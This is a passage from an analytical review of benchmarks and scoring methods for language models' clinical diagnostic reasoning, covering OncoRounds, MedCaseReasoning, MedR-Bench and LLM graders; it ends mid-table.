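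Two neighbouring axes and the line between their points form a triangle. Its area is half the product of the two accuracies, multiplied by the sine of the angle between the axes. The angle is the same all the way round, so it cancels in the division. With accuracies r₁ to r₅ in the order of the axes,

PrIME-LLM = (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5.

The score is the average of the products of neighbouring domains' scores. A model that scores 0.80 in every domain gets 0.64 overall, which looks much worse than 80% but describes the same performance.

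According to the commentary on the Peter Attia MD website, a model with uneven results produces a lopsided polygon with a small area. This is often true, but it depends on where the weak domains lie. All three models in this table have the same average accuracy.

| Accuracies in the order of the axes | Average | PrIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
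| 1.0, 0.5, 1.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Moving the two weak domains apart lowers the score from 0.65 to 0.60, although the model has not changed. With its weak domains side by side, the uneven model scores slightly higher than the perfectly even one. This is because the area equals the square of the average plus the covariance between neighbouring domains, which is positive when weak domains are adjacent. Rao and colleagues list the two weakest domains, differential diagnosis and diagnostic testing, next to each other.

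The choice of order probably mattered little in practice, because the real differences between domains were smaller than those in the table. If accuracy on testing questions is 0.80, the study's statistical model implies about 0.72 for differentials, 0.93 for final diagnoses, 0.85 for management and 0.88 for the miscellaneous questions. The average of the five is 0.836, and the square of that is 0.699. The PrIME-LLM score is 0.698, so the unevenness lowers it by about 0.001.

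Rao and colleagues argue that PrIME-LLM reveals differences between models that raw accuracy obscures, since accuracy varied only from 0.81 to 0.90 while PrIME-LLM ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. Most of the wider spread comes from squaring, which also moves 0.81 and 0.90 further apart, to 0.66 and 0.81. The two measures ranked the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The five separate accuracies are more useful for finding where a model is weak.

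### When the model has to ask

The vignettes in Rao and colleagues' study supply the findings, so a model that interprets a full set of results well may still choose poorly when deciding which tests to order.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called OncoRounds to test this. A specialist in blood diseases wrote 20 new cases, nearly all of them blood cancers and many in patients who had relapsed after treatment. Each case has three rounds: a first visit, a hospital work-up, and a final stage in which genetic results become available. At every turn, the model either requests one item, such as a blood count or a biopsy, or commits to a working diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. Five copies of GPT-5 Mini graded these answers against reference answers that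 other specialists had reviewed, giving 1 point for a correct element, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for an incorrect one.

The 32 models were released between December 2024 and February 2026. They averaged 66.6% for diagnosis, 58.8% for treatment and 43.6% for the differential, which was every model's weakest component. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 68.1%. Newer models tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.51 between score and release date), so there is little reason to expect later models to stop there, although Braitsch and colleagues suggest that the 68% ceiling reflects a qualitative barrier that larger models alone are unlikely to overcome.

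The models made an average of 7.5 requests for information in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57% of the available items in each of the first two rounds, so the drop in requests between those rounds doesn't show that they searched less thoroughly. In the third round they obtained only 26%. Many never obtained the genetic results that determine the exact type of cancer and the treatment.

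In one trace, GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, was given the case of a 32-year-old woman with lymphoma. It noted that she needed a genetic test to check for a more aggressive form that requires intensive treatment. The test was available, but the model did not request it. It assumed the result would be negative and recommended the standard treatment, although the patient had the aggressive form.

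In another case, a 78-year-old man in shock had a fever, a cough and increasing tiredness. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any tests. A blood count would have revealed leukaemia. This is a clear example of premature closure, and a vignette that included the blood count would have hidden the error.

The wording of the task may have contributed to the fall in the third round. The prompt announced the final round and asked for a definitive diagnosis and treatment plan, which some models interpreted as an instruction to stop requesting information. A summary of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning mentions that genetic results could still be requested, raises the possibility that a request would end the case, and concludes that the model must answer. It then treats a mutation in the gene FLT3 as confirmed and bases the treatment on it, but the patient's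 mutation was in a different gene, TP53. The concern about ending the case had some basis, since the benchmark cancelled cases after too many invalid requests. Rerunning the third round with a prompt that invited further requests would show how much the wording mattered.

Some requests also failed for reasons unrelated to clinical judgement. Only 58.8% of requests produced information, while 15.2% were for items not yet available and the software rejected 17.2% as invalid. In a myeloma case, MiniMax M2.5 could not retrieve the bone marrow results because of problems with the benchmark's interface.

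Models that obtained more of the available information had higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.69. Braitsch and colleagues infer that the models' main limitation is failing to seek information, not lacking medical knowledge. The correlation is consistent with this, but better models may both ask more and know more. Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than GLM 4.7 (59.0% versus 50.3%) despite averaging fewer requests per round (three versus 5.6). A direct test would give the same models every item at the start and measure how far their scores rose, but the study did not include one.

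Braitsch and colleagues followed 630 model-case pairs from the first round to the third. The first diagnosis was not fully correct in 323 pairs, and 212 of those (65.6%) were still not fully correct at the end. Of the 307 pairs that began with a correct diagnosis, 151 (49.2%) ended with one. They write that errors persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct diagnoses, but their percentages give a ratio of 1.3.

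The term "early errors" also includes partly correct diagnoses, which named the right family of disease but missed an important detail. These made up two-thirds of the 323 first diagnoses. The reference answer also became more specific from round to round. In one case, "myelodysplastic syndrome", a disorder of the bone marrow, was enough for full credit in the first round. By the third, full credit required acute myeloid leukaemia with its subtype, genetic risk group and history of relapse. Twenty-nine models were right at first, and 26 of them lost full credit by the end, mostly because they named the leukaemia without all the details. Overall, completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17.0% in the first round to 11.6% in the third.

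The models therefore often failed to refine a diagnosis, which matters in blood cancer because the subtype determines the treatment. There is less evidence that they kept diagnosing the wrong disease. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its initial wrong diagnoses, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

**Interviews with simulated patients.** *ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses in 15 models that interviewed patients played by GPT-5. The newest model was Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, from September 2025. On each of up to 15 turns, a model could ask a question, examine the patient or order a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached the correct diagnosis in 72.9% of cases. Other language models scored the interviews. The models did well at justifying their tests, averaging 7.4 to 9.3 out of 10, but none averaged more than 3.8 for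 the completeness of the patient's history or 4.0 for acknowledging uncertainty.

Asking more questions helped only up to a point. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.9 turns and was right in 63.4% of cases, while GPT-4.1-mini averaged 8.3 turns and was right in 71.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right slightly more often than GPT-4.1-mini but averaged only 6.6 turns.

The rubric and the instructions partly explain the low scores. Full marks for history require the model to cover six topics, including allergies, family history and social circumstances, whether or not they bear on the complaint. A physician who asks only what the case calls for would also lose points. Full marks for uncertainty require a plan for checking the diagnosis and a conversation with the patient about the risks. But the instructions required the model to give its diagnosis as a single, specific disease name, after which the interview ended.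 The model could express doubt in the written thoughts that accompanied each action, but it could not give the patient a provisional diagnosis.

### High marks for reasoning and low marks for the list

Braitsch and colleagues also scored the reasoning traces in OncoRounds with an adapted version of R-IDEA, the ten-point scale for doctors' notes. The mean score was 8.22, and 91.1% of the traces scored at least 6, the threshold for high-quality reasoning. The traces received 89.0% of the points for differential diagnosis and 77.5% of the points for considering alternatives. Yet the differentials averaged 43.6% when scored against the reference lists.

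The R-IDEA scores cover only the 17 models that produced full traces, while the 43.6% is an average over all 32. Based on the published tables, those 17 models averaged about 46% on their differentials, so the contrast remains almost as large.

R-IDEA measures whether a trace sets out and prioritises a range of possible diagnoses, while the benchmark's differential score measures whether those diagnoses match the specialists' list. GLM 4.7 scored 1.82 out of 2 on R-IDEA's differential diagnosis component but only 31.8% against the specialists' lists. MiniMax M2.1 had the highest differential score of any model, 61.4%, but ranked twelfth of 17 on R-IDEA.

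A high R-IDEA score can also be accurate for a reasoning trace and still miss the model's main failing. A model that requests only one test may earn credit for reasoning sensibly from the result, even though it should have requested more. Most models made fewer requests from the first round to the third, while their R-IDEA totals rose slightly.

According to the paper's abstract, the R-IDEA scores "decorrelated from accuracy", but the results section reports a moderate, statistically significant positive correlation of 0.56 between a model's R-IDEA score and its overall accuracy. The abstract may be referring to the gap between reasoning scores, which are near the top of the scale, and accuracy, which is near the middle. Such a gap doesn't imply a lack of correlation, since the two measures could rank the models identically even if every model scored much higher on reasoning. For the differential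 alone, the tables give a weaker correlation of about 0.38, which could be due to chance with 17 models.

R-IDEA scores are therefore some evidence of which models are more accurate, but a score of 8 or 9 is weak evidence that a particular list is right. Another reason for caution is that Claude Opus 4.6 assigned these scores and was one of the 17 models.

The study's count of reasoning errors doesn't fill the gap either. The same grader looked for biases such as anchoring and premature closure and found an error in only 8.8% of the traces, while far more of the diagnoses fell short of full credit. The count excluded incomplete work-ups and missed findings, which the benchmark measured in other ways, so it omitted much of what went wrong.

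### How to score a list

A differential diagnosis has no single natural score. It can be too short, too long or badly ordered, and it can omit a life-threatening disease. Top-k accuracy leaves out nearly all of this because it measures only whether the true diagnosis is among the first k listed.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *H-DDx*, wanted to give credit for near misses. Their method uses ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, which is a tree of chapters, sections, categories and subcategories. Each diagnosis brings with it all the branches above it. Bronchiectasis, in which the airways are permanently widened, brings the section for chronic diseases of the lower airways and the chapter for respiratory diseases. For one patient, the score is

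2 × (codes in both lists) / (codes in the reference list + codes in the model's list).

A wrong diagnosis from the right chapter thus earns something, while one from an unrelated chapter adds to the denominator and earns nothing.

Lim and colleagues tested 22 models on 730 synthetic patients, asking for five diagnoses per patient. MediPhi, a small model adapted for medicine, ranked 20th on top-5 accuracy but second on the new score. In one example, a 48-year-old woman has bronchiectasis, and the reference list also contains bronchitis, lung cancer, tuberculosis and acute pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). GPT-4o listed bronchiectasis, but its other four suggestions matched nothing on the reference list, and it scored 0.21. MediPhi omitted bronchiectasis but listed bronchitis, tuberculosis and lung cancer, and scored 0.57.

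Lim and colleagues consider MediPhi's list more coherent and more useful. It is closer to the reference list as a whole, but the score gives no extra weight to the disease the patient has, which MediPhi missed. Closeness in the classification is also an imperfect guide to how similar two diseases look in a patient. A blood clot in the lung can look like pneumonia, but it belongs to the chapter on the circulatory system.

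ClinDEF awards up to ten points for a differential diagnosis. To get full marks, a model must list at least three plausible diagnoses, including one that a doctor must not miss, and rank them by probability with reasons. The rubric does not penalize length.

If the reference list has N diagnoses, OncoRounds awards points only for the N best matches on the model's list. To discourage models from padding their lists, it deducts one point for each entry beyond ten or 2N, whichever is greater. With five reference diagnoses, for example, a model can list ten without penalty.

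The woman with bronchiectasis can serve to compare the rules. Take her five reference diagnoses as the answer key for all of them, and suppose that two models answer as follows:

- The short list has three entries: bronchiectasis, tuberculosis and lung cancer.
- The padded list has ten. It begins with the same three, adds bronchitis and acute pulmonary oedema, and ends with migraine, gout, appendicitis, kidney stones and glaucoma.

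Both models rank their entries and give reasons.

| Rule | Short list | Padded list |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 accuracy | Correct | Correct |
| H-DDx | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| ClinDEF | 10 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |
| OncoRounds | 60% | 100% |
| All-or-nothing (Rao and colleagues) | Fail | Fail |

H-DDx expands the reference list to 13 codes. The short list expands to nine, all among those 13, so the formula gives it 18/22. The padded list expands to all 13 plus another 15 from the five irrelevant diseases, so it scores 26/41.

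H-DDx scores the short list higher and OncoRounds scores the padded one higher, while the other rules give both lists the same score. A strict ClinDEF grader might deduct points for the implausible entries, but the criteria for full marks do not require it. The all-or-nothing rule fails both lists, the short one for its two omissions and the padded one for its five additions.

OncoRounds could give too high a score to a model that lists everything it can think of. Up to the tenth entry, another guess can raise the score but can't lower it. An eleventh entry would reduce the padded list's score to 80% and a twelfth to 60%, so the list would need 13 entries to score below the short list. H-DDx is harder to exploit with random diseases, but padding can raise its scores too. If the five irrelevant entries were emphysema, asthma and three other diseases from the same section as bronchiectasis,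 each would add only one code, and the padded list would score 26/31, or 0.84, more than the short list. Lim and colleagues avoided the problem in their test by fixing the number of diagnoses at five.

Only ClinDEF's rule accounts for how dangerous a condition is. Under the others, omitting acute pulmonary oedema, which can kill within hours, lowers the score no more than omitting bronchitis.

The OncoRounds rule can also understate a model's ability. The short list scores only 60%, even though all three of its entries are correct, because the key has five. This may have lowered the 43.6% average for differentials. In the published excerpts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 Next 80B each listed three alternatives, which could not have earned full marks against a longer key. A sensible alternative that the specialists had not thought of would also earn nothing, and Braitsch and colleagues acknowledge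 that differentials are the most subjective part of their benchmark. Some of the 23-point gap between diagnosis and differential may therefore come from short lists rather than from a failure to weigh alternatives. The average length of the models' lists and the share of their entries that matched the key would show how much.

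## Comparisons of written reasoning with physicians' reasoning

A list of possible diagnoses contains no argument, so scoring the list cannot show whether a model had good reasons for it. Some researchers therefore compare a model's written reasoning with the reasons physicians gave for the same patient. Their usual source is the case report, an article in which physicians describe a patient and explain which diseases they considered and why they rejected all but one. The researchers break this explanation into separate points and count how many the model's text also contains. They call the result recall:

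recall = (physicians' reasons that the model also gives) / (all the physicians' reasons)

For the transplant patient with Wilson disease and psychosis, Llama-3.1-8B gave only one of the physicians' three reasons, so its recall was one in three.

### Recall and accuracy in MedCaseReasoning

That example comes from MedCaseReasoning, which has 14,489 cases. Wu and colleagues started with 98,994 open-access case reports and kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential". OpenAI's o4-mini turned each report into a case presentation, a numbered list of the physicians' reasons with supporting quotations, and a final diagnosis. The model also graded the reports, and the researchers dropped those that described the patient poorly, discussed fewer than two alternatives or stated no diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the remaining 19,428 cases with the original articles, and the researchers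 removed every case it flagged. They reserved 897 cases with detailed reasoning for testing.

Four physicians reviewed 100 of the finished cases. They found no invented details in 98%, and in 92% they agreed that a reader could reasonably infer the diagnosis from the presentation. They judged the listed reasons faithful and relevant in 93%.

The table gives results for six of the models, three of them before and after training on the physicians' reasons.

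| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct at least once in ten tries | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 47.0% | 64.5% | Not measured |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.0% | 48.0% | 64.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 27.2% | 39.8% | 59.0% |
| MedReason-8B | 24.8% | 38.2% | 40.7% |
| MedReason-8B, trained | 30.3% | 50.1% | 52.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1% | 33.2% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 27.8% | 47.9% | 48.5% |
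| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.4% | 28.7% | 32.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained | 24.9% | 42.5% | 48.6% |

The paper's headline accuracy is based on ten tries, so it is of little use to a physician who asks once. The recall scoring also favors the model, because the researchers scored the reasoning from a correct try whenever there was one. A typical trace may therefore contain fewer of the physicians' reasons.

Training raised ten-try accuracy by a relative average of 41% and recall by 29%. (The abstract swaps these two figures.) Llama's ten-try accuracy rose by almost 15 percentage points but its recall by only about three, so it became much better at finding the diagnosis while giving few additional reasons. Llama's ten-try accuracy also rose from 21.2% to 30.8% on 302 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which were not in the training data.

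Across the models, recall correlated with accuracy at 0.71 and with the length of the reasoning trace at 0.79. A longer trace has more chances to include a given reason, and recall does not penalize bad reasons. Wu and colleagues chose to leave out this penalty because a case report may omit good reasons, so counting every extra reason as an error would be unfair.

The trained Llama's answer to the Wilson disease case shows the drawback of this choice. The model diagnosed schizophrenia correctly and gave all three of the physicians' reasons, for a recall of 100%. But it also dismissed the possibility that the patient had stopped taking the anti-rejection drugs and was rejecting the liver, citing a low level of tacrolimus, one of these drugs. A physician would expect a low level if the patient had been missing doses.

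In newer results, too, higher diagnostic accuracy did not mean higher recall of physicians' reasons. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on decision rules from clinical guidelines and compared it with GPT-5 on MedCaseReasoning. GPT-5 diagnosed 55.0% of the cases correctly and the small model 41.4%, but GPT-5 gave 50.8% of the physicians' reasons and the small model 62.8%. The comparison does not show whether GPT-5 overlooked the missing reasons or left them out of its explanation.

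Two physicians compared the small model's and GPT-5's explanations for 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. They found the small model's more complete in 36 of 40 comparisons and GPT-5's in three. However, the selection of cases favoured the small model's explanations, so the result may not hold for other cases.

### True steps and missing steps

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, introduced MedR-Bench, which also checks whether the model's own steps are useful and true. It has 1,453 cases from published reports, 957 about diagnosis and 496 about treatment. A grading system built on GPT-4o calculates three scores:

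- **Efficiency** is the share of the model's steps that add something new. Steps that restate the case, repeat an earlier conclusion or digress do not count.
- **Factuality** is the share of those useful steps that agree with medical knowledge. The system looks for evidence on the web before judging each one.
- **Completeness** is the share of the steps in the case report that the model's text also contains, which is the same idea as recall.

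If eight of the ten steps a model writes are useful, its efficiency is 80%. If six of those eight are true, its factuality is 75%. If the model covers four of the five steps in the case report, its completeness is 80%.

Five models, released between November 2024 and January 2025, took the diagnosis cases with all the test results supplied.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Efficiency | Factuality | Completeness |
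|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8% | 97.2% | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 86.8% | 95.9% | 98.2% | 83.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 85.1% | 71.2% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Baichuan-M1 | 84.4% | 92.8% | 96.8% | 75.1% |
| o3-mini | 83.9% | 94.3% | 94.9% | 75.4% |

Most of the models made few false statements but left out about a fifth to a quarter of the physicians' steps. A factuality score does not measure these omissions because it covers only what the model wrote. One patient in MedCaseReasoning had adult-onset Still's disease, an inflammatory illness that can look like Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks. The physicians ruled out the infection because the rash was salmon-coloured and worsened when the fever spiked. The small model m1-7b-23k missed this reasoning and diagnosed the infection. A model could correctly state that the patient has a fever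 and a rash, and that Rocky Mountain spotted fever can cause both, and its argument could still lead to the wrong treatment.

Completeness counts omissions but gives every step the same weight. In one MedR-Bench case, a young man with displaced lenses in both eyes, unusual facial features and mutations in the ASPH gene had Traboulsi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. O3-mini's answer was "Asperger syndrome (ASPH gene mutation-related disorder)", although Asperger syndrome is a developmental condition with no proven link to that gene. Its completeness was still 83%, or five of the six reference steps. Five of those steps mention Traboulsi syndrome, so o3-mini must have received credit for at least four of them. Its factuality was 80%, slightly higher than the 75% for DeepSeek-R1, which got the diagnosis right.

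A low completeness score can be just as misleading. In another case, a woman had a benign muscle tumour of the vulva. O3-mini diagnosed it correctly and every useful step was true, but its completeness was 67%, partly because it never explicitly ruled out a Bartholin cyst, a blocked gland that forms a similar lump. That omission could matter before a biopsy, but the case text already included the biopsy result and named the tumour, so the model had no need to discuss cysts and very little to diagnose.

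A model may also leave a step out of its answer but include it in other text. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long "thinking" text before its formal answer. The answers contained 78.3% of the physicians' steps, and the thinking text contained 90.8%. Grading only the answers would therefore count many steps as missing that the model had written down.

Completeness also depends on the information available. When the models started without test results and had one chance to request them, DeepSeek-R1's completeness fell to 54.9% and o3-mini's to 50.9%. Some of the physicians' reasons probably relied on results the models had not obtained.

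Researchers can check whether a model states the decisive reason only if they know which reason is decisive. Shen and colleagues used guideline decisions, where a written rule determines which facts matter. Case reports seldom come with such an explicit rule. A response earned credit for its reasoning only if it identified the decisive facts, applied the rule with any exceptions and derived the correct action from them. Their model chose the correct action in 68.3% of 300 cases, but two model graders credited its reasoning in only 58.9% and 60.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the cases and the answer key and was also one of the graders, so physicians need to check these figures.

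### Do models reason alike about similar patients?

Patel (2026) compared the models' arguments with each other in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*. According to research on medical education, experienced physicians use schemas, mental templates that link a type of complaint to its possible causes and the findings that distinguish them. A model with something like these schemas should reason about similar patients in similar ways.

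In March 2026, Patel gave 50 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each model received every case with three different prompts, which produced 750 reasoning traces. The first prompt asked only for a differential diagnosis with probabilities. The second told the model to argue against its leading diagnosis, and the third told it to summarise the problem, test each diagnosis and then defend or revise it.

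GPT-5.4 converted each trace into a graph. Its points represent items such as findings and diagnoses, and its links show how the model related them, for instance that a finding supports a diagnosis, counts against it or distinguishes it from another. In one graph, the model first gives a 60% probability to idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Nodules and enlarged lymph nodes count against this and support sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, which becomes the leading diagnosis at 65%. Patel, a physician, compared 30 graphs with their traces and found 98.4% of the links correct.

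Patel grouped the cases by organ system and clinical similarity, then scored how alike the graphs were on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity between graphs by the same model averaged 0.475 for similar cases and 0.472 for dissimilar ones. None of the 15 combinations of model and prompt showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Similarity between graphs by different models for the same patient averaged 0.488 when both models were correct and 0.484 when both were wrong. Patel takes this as evidence that accuracy and the structure of reasoning are separate things to measure.

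Two models' reasoning about the same patient scored about 0.49, hardly more than one model's reasoning about two unrelated patients. This suggests a problem with the measure, because a score that barely changes when the patient is the same can't be expected to detect that two patients are merely similar.

The reason lies in the score's components, which the table shows for the third prompt with all models pooled. The last column is each component's value for similar cases multiplied by its weight.

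| Component | Weight | Similar cases | Dissimilar cases | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of link used | 0.35 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.306 |
| Share of links that distinguish diagnoses | 0.10 | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.098 |
| Descriptive terms, such as "acute-onset" | 0.10 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | 0.051 |
| Diagnoses in common | 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Findings in common | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
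| Total | 1.00 | 0.456 | 0.458 | 0.456 |

The first two components describe the form of the graph, so two graphs can match on both without sharing any clinical terms. The third is high mainly because about half the pairs had no descriptive terms in either graph, which counts as a perfect match. Shared diagnoses and findings make up about 0.3% of the total score. Even if similar cases had ten times the overlap in diagnoses, the score would rise by only about 0.01.

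Patel recognised this and repeated the analysis with only the clinical content. The overlap was 0.0021 for similar cases and 0.0006 for dissimilar ones. It was higher for similar cases in all 15 combinations, and the difference was significant in seven. This is a weak sign of consistency, but both values are close to the range of 0.0006 to 0.0014 that Patel obtained by shuffling the labels at random.

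The content measure is unreliable. When GPT-5.4 extracted a graph from the same trace twice, the content of the two graphs overlapped by only 0.43. When Claude Opus 4.7 did the second extraction, the overlap was 0.125. Labels must be identical to match, so "low platelets" and "thrombocytopenia" would count as different findings. Patel tried accepting near-synonyms, but this raised the overlap in findings only from 0.002 to 0.003.

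Little overlap may also be appropriate, because all five lung cases formed one group and sound reasoning about two different lung diseases should cite different findings. Patel writes that the models lack the consistency characteristic of experts, but no physicians worked through the cases, so nobody knows how experts would have scored. Elsewhere the paper more carefully describes the result as evidence against detectable schemas, not as proof that the models have no schemas.

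The comparison of 0.488 with 0.484 also does not show that the reasoning behind right and wrong answers was equally good, because two models that make the same mistake for the same reason are as similar as two that are both right.

### Several sound routes to one diagnosis

The main objection to comparing models with case reports is that physicians can reach the same diagnosis in different ways. A model that reasons soundly but differently from the case report will have low recall. The same problem occurs outside diagnosis. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) examined 100 questions about patients' records and found that 87 had at least one other valid interpretation, with its own correct answer.

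Wu and colleagues accept that diagnostic reasoning is subjective. They say that recall measures agreement with physicians' published reasoning and should not be treated as a single gold standard. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that reports may omit steps but consider the reported steps essential. The tumour case is evidence against this because the biopsy made several of those steps unnecessary.

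Using several physicians helps only in part. For *MedAgent-R1* (2026), three annotators independently wrote the points that an answer should contain, and the final list kept those that at least two endorsed. This removes choices peculiar to one annotator, but it can combine different lines of reasoning into one list. If the list combines two sound lines of reasoning that have three steps each and share none, a model that follows one perfectly will score only 50%. Scoring the model against each line of reasoning separately and keeping the higher score would avoid this.

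Jiang and colleagues propose dropping the reference argument in their rubric for expressed reasoning and having raters assess whether each inference is clinically defensible. This accepts any sound line of reasoning but relies more on the raters' judgement. In their review of existing rubrics, they call MedR-Bench a partial proxy for reasoning quality, because it measures agreement with a reference and does not test whether the written steps caused the answer. They also describe MedThink-Bench, which uses step-by-step explanations that experts wrote for its questions.

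### Reasons written with the outcome known

Physicians write case reports after they know the diagnosis. They may leave out an alternative diagnosis that worried them at the time, or include one mainly because it makes a neat contrast. In *DiagTrace*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also built a benchmark from case reports. They warn that the reports are selective summaries that follow the article's narrative, which may not match the order in which events happened.

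Wu and colleagues tried to limit hindsight by ending each presentation before the answer became obvious. They had o4-mini choose the cut-off and Gemini 2.5 Pro flag any case whose reasons relied on later findings. The paper's own sample case shows that these checks did not always work. The presentation describes a 47-year-old woman whose needle biopsy showed ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, and ends with her decision to have the breast removed. The reference diagnosis is sebaceous carcinoma, a rare cancer whose cells resemble those of oil glands. Both reference reasons concern how such cells look or stain under a microscope, and the presentation mentions neither feature. A model that reasoned soundly from the presentation and diagnosed ductal carcinoma would therefore be marked wrong.

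The paper says that some cases of this kind remain, along with others that give the answer away. The physicians who reviewed the cases judged that in 8% of them the diagnosis was either unfaithful to the article or unreasonable to infer.

DiagTrace handles hindsight differently, by telling the model the diagnosis at the start and giving it up to 15 turns to request the findings that led to it. This separates gathering evidence from inferring the disease, but it can't show how the model would investigate a patient whose diagnosis is unknown. Even when told the diagnosis, four models recovered only 58% to 67% of the documented events they could have requested.

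### Case reports in the training data

A model trained on a case report may have memorized the report's reasoning as well as its diagnosis. Memorization would then raise both accuracy and recall, and make the model's reasoning look especially similar to a physician's.

Qiu and colleagues used only reports published after July 2024. The training data of o3-mini ended in October 2023, and that of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking ended in June 2024, before any of the reports were published. The developers of the other three models had not disclosed their cutoff dates, so the researchers could not rule out that those models had memorised the reports. Using these reports also may not prevent memorisation in later models, because their training data may include them.

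MedCaseReasoning is more exposed to memorisation because its reports date back to 2005 and only about 16% appeared after the start of 2024. Wu and colleagues do not list memorisation among their limitations, though they note that they can keep adding new reports. DeepSeek-R1's 32% accuracy on a single try suggests that it did not remember most of the answers, but memory could have helped with some.

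Patel found that the models reasoned about as consistently on cases from before 2023 as on cases from after it, and says this reduces the concern about memorisation. The comparison is weak because it uses the score that barely changes with clinical content. The models also date from late 2025 and early 2026, so their training data may well include cases from both periods.

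## Language models as graders of clinical reasoning

Language models graded the written reasoning in OncoRounds, MedR-Bench and MedCaseReasoning. Using them instead of experts saves time and money. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o-mini graded a set of explanations in 52 minutes for about 80 cents, while experts needed about 62 hours. These savings are worthwhile only if the model can distinguish sound reasoning from fluent writing.

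### What a grader receives and returns

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes the usual setup for grading with a language model. The grader receives the original question, the response, and either a reference answer or a rubric, along with instructions on what to assess, such as correctness or completeness. It returns a structured verdict, which may be one score for the whole response or a yes or no for each criterion. Software then adds up the per-criterion verdicts.

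A grader might receive the case of the young woman with chronic diarrhoea, the reference diagnosis "coeliac disease" and a model's answer. To check the diagnosis, the grader needs to do little more than recognise synonyms. It must read more closely to check whether the answer links her anaemia to poor absorption, but a rubric can specify exactly what to look for. If the grader must judge whether the model gave good reasons for excluding Crohn's disease, and no reference covers the point, it needs the clinical judgement that the test is meant to measure.

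### Forty rare cases with the clues removed

*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) compared graders with clinicians on answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small general model that OpenAI released in 2024, and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small open model trained for medicine. Both models diagnosed 40 published cases of rare disease, each in five versions with progressively less information.

Two physicians and two senior interns scored the 400 answers. Two raters judged each answer on seven qualities, including diagnostic precision, differential reasoning and communication, for a total of 5,600 scores. Each score was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The raters agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.80.

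The table shows how often each model named the correct disease. The first and last rows come from the paper, and the middle rows are calculated from its figures on wrong diagnoses.

| Version of the case | GPT-4o-mini | HuatuoGPT-o1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete report | 95.0% | 77.5% |
| Name of the disease removed | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| Strongest clue also removed | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| Two strongest clues removed | 30.0% | 42.5% |
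| Most major clues removed or made vague | 32.5% | 22.5% |

Ajmal M. and colleagues take GPT-4o-mini's fall of 62.5 points as a sign that it depends more on explicit cues than on robust causal reasoning. But the complete report names the disease, so a model can answer by copying the name. Removing the name alone caused 30 points of the fall, almost half.

The later versions remove evidence that a physician would also need. No physicians attempted them, so nobody knows how many cases remained solvable. In the version with the least information, a wrong diagnosis may have been the one the evidence best supported. Cases that a model failed with more information and then solved with less are better evidence of unstable reasoning.

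GPT-4o-mini wrote almost as well with few clues as with many. In the sparsest version, its answers averaged 0.88 for communication but only 0.45 for diagnostic precision. The raters never scored the depth of its justification below 0.5, even when the diagnosis was wrong. HuatuoGPT often scored 0.25 for depth, so its poor explanations gave readers some warning. Across all the answers, communication and precision correlated at only 0.48.

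The paper also reports a "reasoning-to-output mismatch" of 68.6% for GPT-4o-mini. A program searched the traces behind the model's 86 wrong diagnoses and found the correct disease in 59 of them, compared with 44 of 100 for HuatuoGPT. The prompt had told GPT-4o-mini to list three to five possible diagnoses and eliminate the unlikely ones, so the 68.6% mainly measures how often the correct disease was on the list, much as top-5 accuracy would, rather than how often the model settled on the right diagnosis and then gave another.

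### Graders that passed failed answers

Ajmal M. and colleagues then collected 142 answers that the clinicians had marked as failing and gave them to four model graders. Each grader saw the case, the rubric, the full answer and the correct diagnosis. A score of at least 0.75 counted as a pass.

| Grader | Failed answers it passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 of 138 | 100% |
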